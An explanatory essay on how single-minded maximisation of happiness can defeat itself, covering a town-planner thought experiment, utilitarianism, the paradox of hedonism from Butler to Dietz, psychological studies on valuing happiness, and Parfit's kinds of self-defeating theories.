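# How maximising a single value can defeat it: happiness, ideal designs and misspecified goals

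## What it means for the best plan to be worse by its own standard

An agent maximises a single value when it ranks every available plan by one standard, such as total happiness, and chooses the highest-ranked one. Philosophers and, more recently, computer scientists have described agents that do this and arrive at plans that look absurd. In some of these descriptions, the agent ends up with less of what it was trying to maximise.

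Suppose a town council appoints a planner and tells her to make the town as happy as possible. She compares parks, clinics, shorter working hours and many other ideas, then proposes putting a euphoric drug in the water supply because she estimates that nothing else she can afford would lift the residents' mood as much. Most people who hear the proposal will think something has gone wrong, though they may disagree about what, and the planner can reply that she did exactly what the council asked.

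An agent's criterion is the single standard by which it ranks plans. "As happy as possible" is too vague to rank anything, so the planner decides to add up all the pleasure that residents feel over thirty years and subtract all the pain. That formula is the stated value, the criterion as somebody has put it into words or numbers. Council members may approve the formula and still care about something slightly different. Their phrase could also refer to average happiness rather than the total, and crowding more people into the town could raise the total while lowering the average.

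The formula counts only pleasure and pain. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure or happiness is good in itself, so money, knowledge and even health matter only as far as they bring pleasure or prevent pain. A hedonist in this philosophical sense need not live for parties, as the word suggests in everyday speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* explains that hedonism about a person's well-being leaves open where the pleasure comes from, when it comes and how anyone should try to get it. An ascetic who finds deep contentment in prayer may be doing very well by hedonist standards.

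Utilitarianism bases a view about what to do on a view about what is good. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone, than any other act open to the agent. Their view is a form of consequentialism, which holds that rightness depends only on consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic view into eleven claims, including hedonism and maximising, and notes that most of them are logically independent. A value pluralist, who thinks that several things are good in themselves, can therefore maximise too. G. E. Moore's version of utilitarianism, for example, counted beauty and knowledge alongside pleasure. A value monist thinks that only one thing is good in itself, and hedonists are the best-known monists.

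A naive maximiser picks the plan it estimates will score highest on its criterion, and ignores other goods, its own errors and the effects of being an agent that chooses this way. A sophisticated maximiser has the same criterion but allows for its errors, what the criterion depends on and the effects of its own motives. *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes two uses of these terms. In one, the naive agent insists on being motivated by the criterion at every moment. In the other, the naive agent overlooks less visible effects, such as the loss of trust when people break common moral rules. The planner could easily be naive in both ways.

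Sophistication is possible because a standard for judging results doesn't also have to be a method for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where total return makes an investment good, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund.

### Why nothing can beat a true maximum

Railton (1984) mentions in a footnote to *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* that a society with happiness as its sole goal might end up less happy than one that pursues a wider range of goals. Taken literally, this can look impossible. Let V(p) be the happiness that plan p would really produce, counting every effect, and let m be the available plan with the highest V. If m is worse by its own standard, then some other available plan q has V(q) > V(m), so m did not have the highest V. If friendship, art and honest government would make the town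 happier than the drug would, then a maximiser of happiness should choose them.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a version of this argument for groups. He takes consequentialism to give everyone one shared aim, that outcomes be as good as possible, and asks whether people could be certain to make things worse by successfully following it. Someone follows it successfully when he does the act, of those open to him, that makes the outcome best. If the acts of a group together produce the best possible outcome, nobody in the group could have improved on it by acting differently, so everyone has followed the theory. The best outcome therefore never requires anyone to disobey the theory. Parfit applies the same reasoning to a single person who wants his own life to go well and makes many choices over the years, and to pluralist theories, as long as everyone has the same aims.

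The argument does not guarantee the best outcome when each person does the best thing open to them. Parfit imagines two people who each choose among three acts, A, B and C. If both choose A, the outcome is third-best, and either of them would make it bad by switching alone. If one chooses B and the other C, they get one of the two best outcomes. So two people who both choose A have each done the best they could, given what the other did, but have still missed the best result. Parfit concludes that the theory is indeterminate here, because it does not direct them towards the best outcome, though it does not direct them away from it either. A planner who could set policy for the whole town would not have this problem.

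Whether a plan defeats itself also depends on which plans it is compared with. Railton counts an act as available if the person would succeed in performing it if he tried, and he lets the description of an act include the intention behind it. If nobody can bring about a town where everyone is euphoric and every pump still works, the drug plan does not defeat itself by producing less happiness than that town would. If the planner's motive affects how a plan turns out, the plan's description must include the motive. Otherwise, the plan ranked highest may not be the best one available.

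Bad luck is a separate matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. The result was terrible, but the choice was good by its expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. In Parfit's illustration, a nine-in-ten chance of gaining a benefit B and a one-in-ten chance of losing twice as much have an expected value of 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B. The argument about maxima holds for both actual and expected value, if the same measure is used for both plans. Mixing the two measures creates a false paradox, in which the plan with the highest expected value looks self-defeating merely because it turned out badly.

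What a naive maximiser actually selects is the plan with the highest estimate, E(p), and nothing ensures that E matches V. Nor does anything ensure that V matches W, the value that the author of the goal had in mind. A claim that the "best" plan is worse by its own lights has to point to a gap somewhere, and there are at least five candidates:

- The motive can spoil the result, as when residents who keep checking whether they are happy enjoy their days less.
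- Other agents can respond to the plan, or to the sort of planner who would choose it, for instance by refusing to drink from the tap.
- The planner's estimates can be wrong.
- The plan can destroy what the value depends on, such as the people who keep the town running.
- The stated value can differ from the value meant.

A misstated value differs from the other gaps in this list because it separates V from W. The plan may deliver all the pleasure the planner promised and still disappoint the council. The other gaps separate E from V, so the plan delivers less pleasure than she estimated.

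### Three verdicts on a plan

People who object to the drug may be making any of three complaints.

A pluralist may judge the plan worse by values other than happiness. Residents on the drug have lost some of their freedom and do not know what is happening to them, and the pluralist counts those losses however the residents feel. A hedonist can accept these facts but deny that they matter except through their effects on pleasure and pain.

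People may judge the best plan worse by the value behind the stated goal. The formula in the council's instruction captured only part of what the council wanted. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists everyday examples of the same gap, such as measuring test scores when people care about education, or gross domestic product when they care about welfare. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a paper on the dangers of AI, describes an extreme case, in which someone modifies an accurate description of human values and optimises the world for the modified version. If human value is fragile in the paper's sense, that world will not be valuable by the original description.

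Or they may judge it worse by the criterion itself, because some other available plan would have produced more pleasure, less pain, or both.

An invented example keeps the complaints apart. The town has 1,000 residents, and a unit of pleasure is one resident spending one year one point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The planner has three designs:

- Drugged water, which she expects to hold everyone at 9 points for thirty years.
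- Managed comfort, with warm homes, good clinics and a town newspaper that prints only cheerful news, true or not. Residents average 6 points.
- Open town, with the same homes and clinics, an honest newspaper and public votes on spending. Residents worry a little more and average 5.5 points.

The drug works for five years. But people who feel wonderful whatever happens stop mending the pumps and turning up for shifts at the clinic, so the average falls to 2 for the remaining twenty-five years. The design yields 1,000 × (9 × 5 + 2 × 25) = 95,000 units, instead of the 270,000 the planner expected. Suppose also that the council meant "happiness" to be pleasure that residents would still endorse if they knew where it came from.

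| Design | Pleasure expected (thousands of units) | Pleasure produced (the criterion) | Pleasure residents would endorse (the value meant) | Freedom, knowledge and friendship, 0–10 (other values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugged water | 270 | 95 | 20 | 1 |
| Managed comfort | 180 | 180 | 110 | 4 |
| Open town | 165 | 165 | 150 | 8 |

The naive planner reads only the column of expected pleasure and picks the drug. Managed comfort would have been the better choice by that criterion, because it produces almost twice as much pleasure. The open town best serves the value the criterion was meant to capture, since few residents would endorse a good mood caused by a drug secretly added to their tap water. The open town also offers more freedom, knowledge and friendship, whether or not the council cares about them.

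Suppose instead that machines mended the pumps and staffed the clinic, and that the drug kept working for all thirty years. It would then produce the full 270,000 units, far more than anything else on the list, and the plan would no longer defeat itself. The other complaints would still stand. If the council had also meant pleasant feeling from any source, it would have no complaint of its own left. Only the appeal to freedom, knowledge and friendship would remain, and the planner would have to argue about whether hedonism is true.

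Making the planner more sophisticated helps with only part of the problem. With the original facts, a sophisticated maximiser of pleasure would foresee the broken pumps and choose managed comfort. That choice would be correct by her criterion, but the council would still have a newspaper full of falsehoods that it never wanted.

Pursuing a criterion is self-defeating in the strict sense only when it produces less of what the criterion measures than an available alternative would. Much writing about single-minded maximisers confuses this verdict with the other two, and the confusion is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporaries of Bentham and Mill objected that hedonism makes push-pin, a simple game, as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Some hedonists answer that poetry almost always gives more, because its pleasures last longer and lead to others.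 That may well be true, but it is a claim about pleasure, and the objection was about other values. A critic who thinks poetry has a worth of its own would still think so if push-pin gave more pleasure.

Self-defeat may count against the criterion or only against the person pursuing it. Parfit imagines stealing whenever he believes he will not be caught, and often being wrong about that. Honesty would have served his interests better, but he blames himself and not the theory that he should do what is best for himself. He does not think the theory is too difficult to follow. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, doubts this. He argues that most people find it hard to know what will be best for them, and that some moral code might guide them to their own good more reliably than their own judgement does. If they were also psychologically unable to believe this when it mattered,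 he would consider that a potentially serious criticism of the theory.

Both points seem partly right about the town. The drug yields 95,000 units of pleasure, while another design yields 180,000. This comparison can show that "choose whatever you expect to produce the most pleasure" is a bad instruction to give this planner. It cannot show that pleasure is the wrong thing to measure, because the comparison is itself made in units of pleasure.

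## Why people who aim only at happiness may get less of it

The paradox of hedonism holds that people who want nothing for its own sake except their own happiness get less of it than they would if they also cared about other things. The problem lies in their motives, whereas the planner in the town example went wrong because she did not foresee the broken pumps, and better information would have corrected her. Most single-minded pursuits don't defeat themselves in this way. Dietz (2018) observes in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism* that people who ultimately care only about doing well in school, sport or work usually do better at it than people who care about other things too, because they won't sacrifice it for anything else. An account of the paradox therefore has to explain why happiness is different.

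Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and moral philosopher, gave the classic statement of the paradox in his sermons of 1726. He distinguished self-love, the desire for one's own happiness, from "particular passions" such as hunger, curiosity, compassion and ambition. He argued that people become happy by satisfying these passions. Without them, self-love would have "absolutely nothing at all to employ itself about". From this he argued that self-love and benevolence need not conflict, since a person who wants to be happy needs to want other things too, and the good of other people can be one of them.

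John Stuart Mill came to a similar view after a severe depression in his early twenties. In his *Autobiography* of 1873, he wrote that he never stopped believing happiness was the purpose of life, but had come to think people could reach it only by aiming at something else, such as the happiness of others or an art pursued for its own sake. He added, "Ask yourself whether you are happy and you cease to be so." This goes beyond Butler's point about desires, because it implies that even someone with many other passions could become less happy by paying attention to whether they are happy.

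In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick agreed that much of our pleasure, perhaps most, comes from satisfying impulses that do not aim at pleasure, and that self-love can occupy the mind so much that those impulses weaken. He called this the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism". Egoistic hedonism is the view that each person should seek his own greatest happiness. Sidgwick thought this pursuit was "practically self-limiting" rather than "necessarily self-defeating and futile", because a rational egoist would put the goal partly out of mind.

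Sidgwick saw little difficulty in setting aside the aim of happiness for a while. People often forget their original goals and come to care about the means. A man who takes up tennis to enjoy himself soon wants to win, and during the match he isn't thinking about enjoyment. The desire for pleasure and the desire for other things can alternate, even if it isn't easy to feel both at once. Sidgwick thought that even a man who began with no desire except for pleasure could come to take an interest in something by working at it, and added that nobody really starts with only that desire.

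Sidgwick conceded that an egoist misses the special joy some people find in complete self-renunciation, because a man cannot both wish to secure his happiness and be willing to lose it. He thought this joy too rare to count for much. Apart from this, Sidgwick's egoist is a sophisticated maximiser of his own happiness.

### Ways in which the pursuit could fail

One reason may be that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. For example, they overrate the effect of a higher income and underrate the effect of a long commute. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) add in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating* that people underestimate how quickly they get used to a change, so they chase lasting material gains that soon stop pleasing them. People who make wealth a central goal report lower well-being, but they are also more likely to have had troubled childhoods,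 which could explain both the lower well-being and the interest in money.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the explanation based on bad forecasts to its rivals. But bad forecasts alone don't produce a paradox, because people who pursue friendship or knowledge make them too. A defender of this explanation must also say why hedonists lose more happiness through their mistakes than these people do.

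Love, friendship and community are among the greatest sources of pleasure, but the philosopher Michael Stocker argued that someone who does everything for the sake of his own pleasure can't have them, because he cannot act for a friend's sake. The Internet Encyclopedia's answer is that a well-informed hedonist would cultivate these goods as a means to pleasure. That works only if Sidgwick was right that a person can start caring about something because he has a further reason to. This seems plausible enough with friends, since plenty of people join a choir because they are lonely and end up caring about the other singers.

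People may also lose interest in an activity when they treat it as a means to an end. Schooler and colleagues compare a person who goes to a concert to hear the music with one who goes to become happy. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who receive an outside reward for an activity enjoy it less for its own sake. Happiness might work like such a reward if the concertgoer regards it as separate from the music, though the reward studies did not test this analogy.

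Butler's explanation was that pleasure consists in satisfying desires for things other than pleasure. This seems too narrow as a definition, because people can also take pleasure in pleasure itself. They can feel content about being relaxed or grateful for being euphoric, and Butler himself mentioned the pleasure of knowing that one will be happy later. But Sidgwick needed only the weaker claim that a large share of human pleasure arises in the way Butler described, and these examples don't contradict it.

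Watching one's own feelings could harm even someone with many other desires. It takes attention away from the activity, can make people overlook subtle pleasures, and prompts them to compare how they feel with how they ought to feel. Schooler and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment in which people who scrutinised their own amusement at cartoons found the cartoons less funny. They also cite research on flow, which is deep absorption in a challenging task. People in flow are too busy to notice whether they are happy, but afterwards they describe the experience as among the best they know.

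Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, point out that people who value something highly both try harder to get it and judge their results by a stricter standard. For most goals the stricter standard does no damage, since a student who is disappointed with a good grade still has the grade. But being disappointed at how happy you feel makes you less happy. Mauss and colleagues expect this to happen mostly when things are going well. People rarely blame themselves for feeling low after a friend's accident, but feeling flat at their own birthday party seems to need an explanation.

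*The pursuit of happiness*, a study of reinforcement learning, gives a small illustration using simulated agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each agent's "happiness" depended partly on its expectations. Agents with unreasonably high aspirations were very unhappy, as expected from the model's design, but they also learned worse behaviour. Agents with very low aspirations were very happy but collected little reward, so lowering one's standards has a drawback if one cares about anything besides feeling good.

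### Dietz's argument from belief and evidence

All these explanations rest on facts about human psychology that might have been otherwise. Dietz looks for one that would hold for any rational being. He starts with Butler's link between pleasure and desire and repairs it. Pleasure can't require that a desire really be satisfied, he argues, because Al Gore may briefly have been happy in 2000 when he believed, wrongly, that he had won the presidency. What seems to matter is the belief that one is getting what one wants. The argument then needs four premises:

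1. A person is pleased at a given time only if, and because, there is something that she then desires for its own sake and believes to be the case.
2. A rational person believes something only in response to what she takes to be evidence that it is true whether or not she comes to believe it.
3. The hedonist, throughout her life, desires nothing for its own sake except her own pleasure.
4. She is rational and well informed, and knows that she will remain so.

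Suppose that the hedonist, Clara, has never been happy. By premises 1 and 3, she can become happy only by believing that she is happy now or will be later. She is well informed, so she will believe this only if it is true. But it can be true only because she believes, at some time, that she is or will be happy.

If that belief is the one she is now considering, premise 2 rules it out, because only her believing it would make it true. It could instead be a belief she will form on Tuesday. But Tuesday's belief would need support from Wednesday's, and so on, and the chain must end because Clara will die one day. Two beliefs cannot support each other either. Suppose she would be happy today because she expects to be happy tomorrow, and happy tomorrow because she will remember being happy today. Tomorrow's happiness then depends on what she believes now. She knows this, so she cannot rationally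 expect to be happy tomorrow, and she never becomes happy.

Dietz compares Clara to Miranda, a sick woman in a puzzle by the philosopher Peter Cave. Miranda has taken a placebo that will cure her only if she believes it will. Once she learns that the pill is a placebo, she has no evidence for that belief. A woman who also loved running would easily escape Clara's trouble, because she could start to run, see that she was running, and be pleased.

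Each premise can be disputed. Against premise 1, the Internet Encyclopedia mentions pleasant surprises, in which people enjoy something they had never wanted. A defender can reply that the premise requires a desire only at the moment of pleasure, and the desire might arrive with the surprise. Drugs seem to be a stronger objection, since the warm glow of an opioid does not appear to depend on a belief. If pleasure is a kind of feeling, as one leading family of theories holds, then Clara can get it from a hot bath. But the pleasures of a bath, a joke and a victory have no obvious feeling in common, which is a difficulty for those theories. Dietz doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

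Under premise 2, Clara may not form a belief that would become true as soon as she formed it. If truth is the only aim of rational belief, it is hard to see what would be wrong with that belief. Dietz borrows an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr, in which a benevolent spirit makes whatever you believe about the winners of horse races come true. Dorr thinks it would still be irrational to settle on a winner without evidence. Not everyone will agree, since a person who trusts the spirit also knows that she can't be wrong.

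Sidgwick's remarks weaken premise 3, since nobody begins with a single desire and people can acquire new ones. The premise also leaves out pain, which hedonists normally want to avoid for its own sake. If Clara does, she can be pleased to notice that nothing hurts, which is true whatever she believes about it. Premise 1 allows this, so the strict result seems to hold only for a hedonist who is indifferent to pain.

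Premise 4 does not describe real people, who are neither perfectly rational nor fully informed about themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that an argument about ideal agents has little practical use. Dietz replies that a milder paradox may remain if we relax these assumptions. A late convert to hedonism could remember earlier pleasures and enjoy having had them, but only as much as she cares about having once been happy. Dietz also offers a weaker version of the argument, which treats both principles as generalisations. Much human pleasure does come from believing that we have got what we wanted, and people do tend to believe only what they think is true independently of their believing it. This version is easier to accept than the original, but it no longer covers every rational being.

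If the ambitious version did succeed, Clara's trouble would come from her good reasoning and self-knowledge, so nobody could dismiss it as a human weakness. Unselfishness would also fail to cure it. Imagine two lovers who each desire only the other's pleasure. Each can be pleased only if they believe the other will be, so neither has anything to be pleased about in the first place. Under Stocker's explanation, altruists have much better prospects because they can have friends.

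### Using the paradox against hedonism itself

In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz (2021) tries to show that what happens to people who single-mindedly pursue happiness bears on whether pleasure is the only good, a connection that is not obvious. He argues against combining hedonism about well-being with welfarism, the view that only what contributes to well-being is desirable for its own sake. Together, these views imply that pleasure is the only thing desirable for its own sake. A hedonist could avoid the argument by rejecting welfarism, but Dietz thinks that would be a significant concession.

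Dietz argues that rational people do not desire something for its own sake if they believe it is not desirable for its own sake. People who accept the target view believe that nothing except pleasure is desirable for its own sake. If they are rational, they therefore desire only pleasure for its own sake, and by the paradox they will have serious trouble getting any. Dietz also proposes an "acceptability requirement" that, other things equal, we should reject a theory of value if rational people who accept it will be significantly prevented from getting what it counts as desirable. So, other things equal, we should reject the target view.

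To support the link between believing something is desirable and desiring it, Dietz imagines a friend who insists that New York is the only desirable city to live in but can't wait to move to Omaha. Something seems wrong with the friend. Ice cream is a harder case, because most people would deny that the taste of chocolate is desirable in itself, yet wanting it isn't irrational. Dietz answers that these people may only mean that the taste's value depends on their liking it, which is compatible with wanting it for its own sake.

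The acceptability requirement is based on the idea that people look to ethics for guidance. Many philosophers reject requirements of this kind, because a theory might be true even if believing it does harm. Dietz allows for that possibility with the phrase "other things equal". He also points out that even people who reject the argument's conclusion can learn from it that the paradox, the target view, the link between belief and desire, and the acceptability requirement cannot all be correct. Sidgwick's tennis player would have to give up the link, because he wants to win for an hour while still believing that only pleasure matters.

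If the argument works against hedonism, it also works against desire theories, which hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. A rational welfarist who believed such a theory would come to desire only that her desires be satisfied, which would leave her with no other desires to satisfy.

Hybrid theories hold that what is good for someone is to have certain worthwhile things, such as friends or knowledge, while also desiring them. A rational believer in such a theory would desire the package, "having friends while desiring to have friends", and would not desire friends for their own sake. But the package includes desiring friends for their own sake, so she can never have it. Dietz notes that these theories are more vulnerable to this objection than hedonism. The objection applies to hedonism only if pleasure depends on desire, which is disputed, whereas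 the other two theories include desire in well-being itself.

Desire theory, hedonism and hybrid theory all have versions that avoid this problem. A desire theorist can say that hiking itself is good for her, and that her desire to hike explains why. She can then want to hike for its own sake, go hiking and be satisfied. A hedonist can likewise say that the good things in a person's life are whatever she takes pleasure in, and that her pleasure explains why they are good. A hybrid theorist can say that friendship itself is good for a person when she desires it. Dietz adds that a hedonist of this kind would stop wanting to hike for its own sake if she learned that she took no pleasure in it.

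The repair changes the hedonist's list of what is good, though it keeps her explanation of why things are good. She began by saying that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and she now says that hiking, music and friendship are good in themselves for those who enjoy them.

### Music, parties and a figure skater

Experiments can test the psychological claims, though not the argument about Clara. Schooler and colleagues played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. They expected its discords to leave listeners unsure whether they were enjoying themselves. Some participants just listened. Others tried to feel as happy as possible, moved a slider to show how happy they felt from moment to moment, or did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after the music, and adjusted a drawn face between a frown and a smile.

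Participants who used the slider were less happy afterwards on both the rating scale and the face. Trying to be happy mainly lowered reported mood. The manuscript gives no sample size or effect sizes, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Because they assigned the instructions, the results can't be explained by unhappy people choosing to monitor themselves. It is less clear what the instructions changed. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring may have made people's reports more accurate, while the other listeners may have assumed that the music had cheered them up. Moving a slider through a whole piece of music is also a chore, which could itself have lowered people's mood.

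In a second study, they surveyed 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999 and asked them afterwards how it had gone. About 83% enjoyed the night less than they had expected, by an average of 1.62 points on a ten-point scale. The shortfall was 2.43 points for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small celebration and 0.9 for those who had planned no celebration.

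The researchers read this as a sign that trying hard to have a good time can backfire. But they measured disappointment as enjoyment minus expectation, and a person can be more disappointed than her neighbour and still have enjoyed the evening more. Let E be how much someone expected to enjoy the night and A how much she did. In their regression, each extra point of E went with a fall of 0.82 in A − E. If the coefficient is in scale points, and the other predictors are held fixed, then A − E = c − 0.82E, so A = c + 0.18E, which means that people with higher hopes enjoyed the night slightly more. The result for time is better evidence of a backfire, since people who expected to spend longer on preparations had lower scores even after the researchers allowed for expectations. But the survey can't show that the preparations caused the lower scores.

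Mauss and colleagues first surveyed 59 women in the Denver area who had recently been through a stressful event. They measured how highly the women valued happiness and compared this with their well-being. Among women under less stress, those who valued happiness more had a worse balance of positive to negative mood (a standardised coefficient of −0.75), lower life satisfaction (−0.60) and more symptoms of depression (0.59). Among women under high stress, all the coefficients were close to zero.

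These are large associations in a small sample, and the questionnaire may have helped to produce them. One of its seven items, that the respondent values things only as far as they affect her personal happiness, is close to hedonism. Another reads, "I would like to be happier than I generally am." Unhappy people have good reason to agree with that whatever their values. Mauss and colleagues reply, fairly but not decisively, that unhappiness would not explain why the link appeared only under low stress.

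Their experiment tested cause more directly by randomly assigning 69 young women to read either a paragraph about the benefits of happiness or the same paragraph about the benefits of accurate judgement. Each then watched a two-minute film of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a husband losing his wife. Among those who saw the skater, the women who had read about happiness reported a lower ratio of positive to negative emotion. Which paragraph they had read accounted for about 15% of the variation in this ratio. An indirect measure of mood, in which the women rated how much they liked two abstract shapes, gave a similar result, at 18%. Among those who saw the sad film, neither measure differed reliably between the two groups.

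The women who had read about happiness were also more disappointed with their feelings during the happy film, averaging 3.06 on a nine-point scale against 1.71 for the others. When Mauss and colleagues controlled for disappointment, the effect of the paragraph on reported emotion was no longer significant. They conclude that disappointment made the women feel worse. But they measured disappointment after the film and did not manipulate it, so the women could have reported disappointment because they already felt low. Disappointment was also only weakly related to the ratings of the shapes, where Mauss and colleagues suggest that self-monitoring may matter more.

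### Wanting, monitoring or judging

The experiment gives some reason to think that wanting happiness does not by itself make people feel worse. Women who read about happiness tried harder to feel good during both films, but felt worse only during the happy one. If trying were enough to do harm, they should have felt worse during the sad film too. Still, effort might distract people more when there is something to enjoy, so the result does not rule out trying as a cause.

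*Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) separated two attitudes that earlier research had mixed together. Some people aspire to happiness, which means they see it as a very important goal. Others are concerned about their happiness and worry about whether they have enough of it. Only concern was associated with worse well-being. People who were concerned about their happiness had lower life satisfaction, more symptoms of depression and more negative reactions to good events (Medical Xpress, 2024). The study used questionnaires, so the association may arise because depressed people worry more about being happy. The distinction still suggests an explanation for a puzzle in the older findings, since Mauss's questionnaire included items about both attitudes.

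Attempts to repeat the older findings have had mixed results. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, a replication study, supports the original link and finds better results for "prioritising positivity", or arranging one's days around activities that tend to bring good feelings. The same paper describes a later experiment in which people led to value happiness reported feeling lonelier. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* found only part of the pattern in a sample of Spanish women. Those who valued happiness more had more negative feelings, but there was no reliable overall effect on the other two measures of well-being.

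Culture seems to matter too. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* describes research by Brett Ford and colleagues linking valuing happiness to lower well-being among American students but higher well-being among students in Japan and Taiwan. Ford's explanation is that people in East Asia tend to think of happiness as something shared, so those who value it spend more time with others. If that is right, whether valuing happiness lowers well-being depends on how people pursue it.

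Other people's expectations may have a similar effect to one's own. A survey of 7,443 people in 40 countries, *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being*, found that those who felt pressure to be happy and not sad tended to have poorer well-being, especially in happier countries. The survey collected data at only one point in time, and the paper draws no causal conclusion.

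There is also evidence that deliberately trying to become happier can work. DailyGood's *How to Stop Overthinking Your Happiness* describes research by the psychologist Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues in which happiness exercises helped most when people were motivated and worked at them. The motivated participants had chosen to join a programme meant to make them happier, so they presumably wanted to be happy. *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?*, a research synthesis, lists several doubts about raising happiness, including the worry that pursuing it defeats itself, and reports that researchers have discarded most of these doubts.

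Together, these findings suggest that judging one's feelings against a demanding standard is the most likely source of harm. Monitoring plausibly contributes, since a person can't find her feelings inadequate without checking them, and the music experiment suggests that checking may do some harm alone. Wanting to be happy seems mostly harmless. The case for causation depends heavily on the 35 women who watched the skater, and none of these studies tested people who wanted only happiness. A proper test of Butler's claim would need such people, who may be hard to find.

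The evidence supports Sidgwick's advice fairly well. Someone follows that advice if she plans her week around friends and music because they tend to make her happy, and then pays attention to the friends and the music.

### Job seekers who wanted the best

Related research compares maximisers, who look for the best option in whatever they choose, with satisficers, who stop when they find something good enough. In *Doing Better But Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) measured the tendency to maximise in students in the autumn of their final year and followed them as they looked for work. Students with a strong tendency to maximise found jobs with starting salaries 20% higher than the others did, but they were less satisfied with those jobs and felt worse throughout the search.

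Iyengar and colleagues attribute the difference to maximisers relying more on outside sources of information and dwelling on the options they had and the ones they had missed. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, maximisers were more likely to fantasise about jobs they had not applied for and to wish they had pursued more.

If these students wanted a high salary, they did not defeat their own purpose, because they got one. But they did badly in terms of happiness, which some of them may have expected the salary to bring. If happiness was their aim all along, they were pursuing it through salary, which is easier to compare across job offers, and making those comparisons may have left them less happy.

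It is uncertain whether looking for the best job made the students less satisfied, because the researchers measured the students' tendency to maximise rather than assigning it. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) had already found in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* that, across seven samples, maximisers tended to be less happy, less optimistic, and more prone to depression and regret. Students like that might well have been dissatisfied with any job, however they had found it. To separate the effect of the search from that of temperament, researchers would have to tell some students at random to keep looking for the best job and others to accept the first good one.

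## Moral theories whose followers do worse by the theory's own aim

Parfit treats the paradox of hedonism, which concerns people who want to be happy, as one case of a problem that can affect any theory about what people should try to achieve. He distinguishes between harm caused by people's acts and harm caused by their motives, and between harm that a single follower can suffer and harm that arises only when many people follow the theory.

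Take any theory T, and call the goals it sets for a person his T-given aims. If T is the view that each person should make his own life go as well as possible, then his T-given aim is a good life for himself. As with consequentialism, he successfully follows T when he does the available act that best achieves these aims. Parfit defines four kinds of self-defeat:

- T is *indirectly individually* self-defeating when someone's attempt to achieve his T-given aims makes them, on the whole, worse achieved.
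- T is *indirectly collectively* self-defeating when the attempts of several people to achieve their T-given aims have this effect.
- T is *directly individually* self-defeating when anyone who successfully follows T is certain to make his own T-given aims worse achieved than if he had not.
- T is *directly collectively* self-defeating when a group whose members all successfully follow T is certain to leave each member's T-given aims worse achieved than if none of them had.

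The definitions of indirect self-defeat refer to attempts, but Parfit isn't much interested in failed attempts. He focuses on cases where a person could always choose the best available act and still be worse off for being disposed to do so. Adams makes this explicit by counting harm that results from a desire or disposition to follow the theory.

### Kate's books and a car in the desert

Parfit's main example is Kate, a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as she can. This desire makes her work rewarding, and if it were much weaker, she would find the work boring. But she often works until she collapses from exhaustion and is then depressed for a while. Kate is a hedonist about her own good, and she knows that she would be happier if she worked a little less hard.

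Suppose Kate's passion for her books brings her 10 units of happiness a year and her collapses take away 3, which leaves 7. If she cared only enough to work sensible hours, she would be bored and get 4. If she cared just as much but always stopped in time, she would get 10, but that is psychologically impossible. Kate therefore does best by keeping a desire that regularly makes her act against her own happiness. If she became what Parfit calls "never self-denying", and never did anything she believed would be worse for her, she would drop from 7 to 4.

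Parfit has Kate answer the objection that nothing forces her to keep writing until she collapses. She replies that she would stop earlier only if her desire were weaker, and that weakening it would make her worse off overall. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because her overwork is irrational by her own theory, but it is rational for her to keep the desire that causes it.

Another of Parfit's cases does not depend on hedonism. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises a passing driver a large reward for a lift home, but he can pay it only when they get there. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what would be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he will not pay. The driver can see this and leaves him there for the night. If he had been disposed to keep his promises, he would have lost the money but got home.

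Parfit denies that either case refutes the self-interest theory. Under the theory, the stranded man's one ultimate aim is that his life go as well as possible for him, and being never self-denying is not part of that aim. If he would be better off as a trustworthy person, the theory implies that he should become one if he can, and so lose the disposition that leaves him in the desert overnight.

### Two prisoners

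Direct self-defeat has a different structure. The police question Rosa and Tom separately about a crime they committed together, and neither can influence what the other does. Parfit gives these sentences:

| | Tom confesses | Tom stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa confesses | 10 years each | Rosa 0, Tom 12 |
| Rosa stays silent | Rosa 12, Tom 0 | 2 years each |

Whatever Tom does, Rosa takes two years off her own sentence by confessing and adds ten to his. The same is true of Tom. If both do what is best for themselves, they serve ten years each, when they could have served two each by staying silent. The self-interest theory is therefore directly collectively self-defeating. It is not directly individually self-defeating, because each saved two years by confessing.

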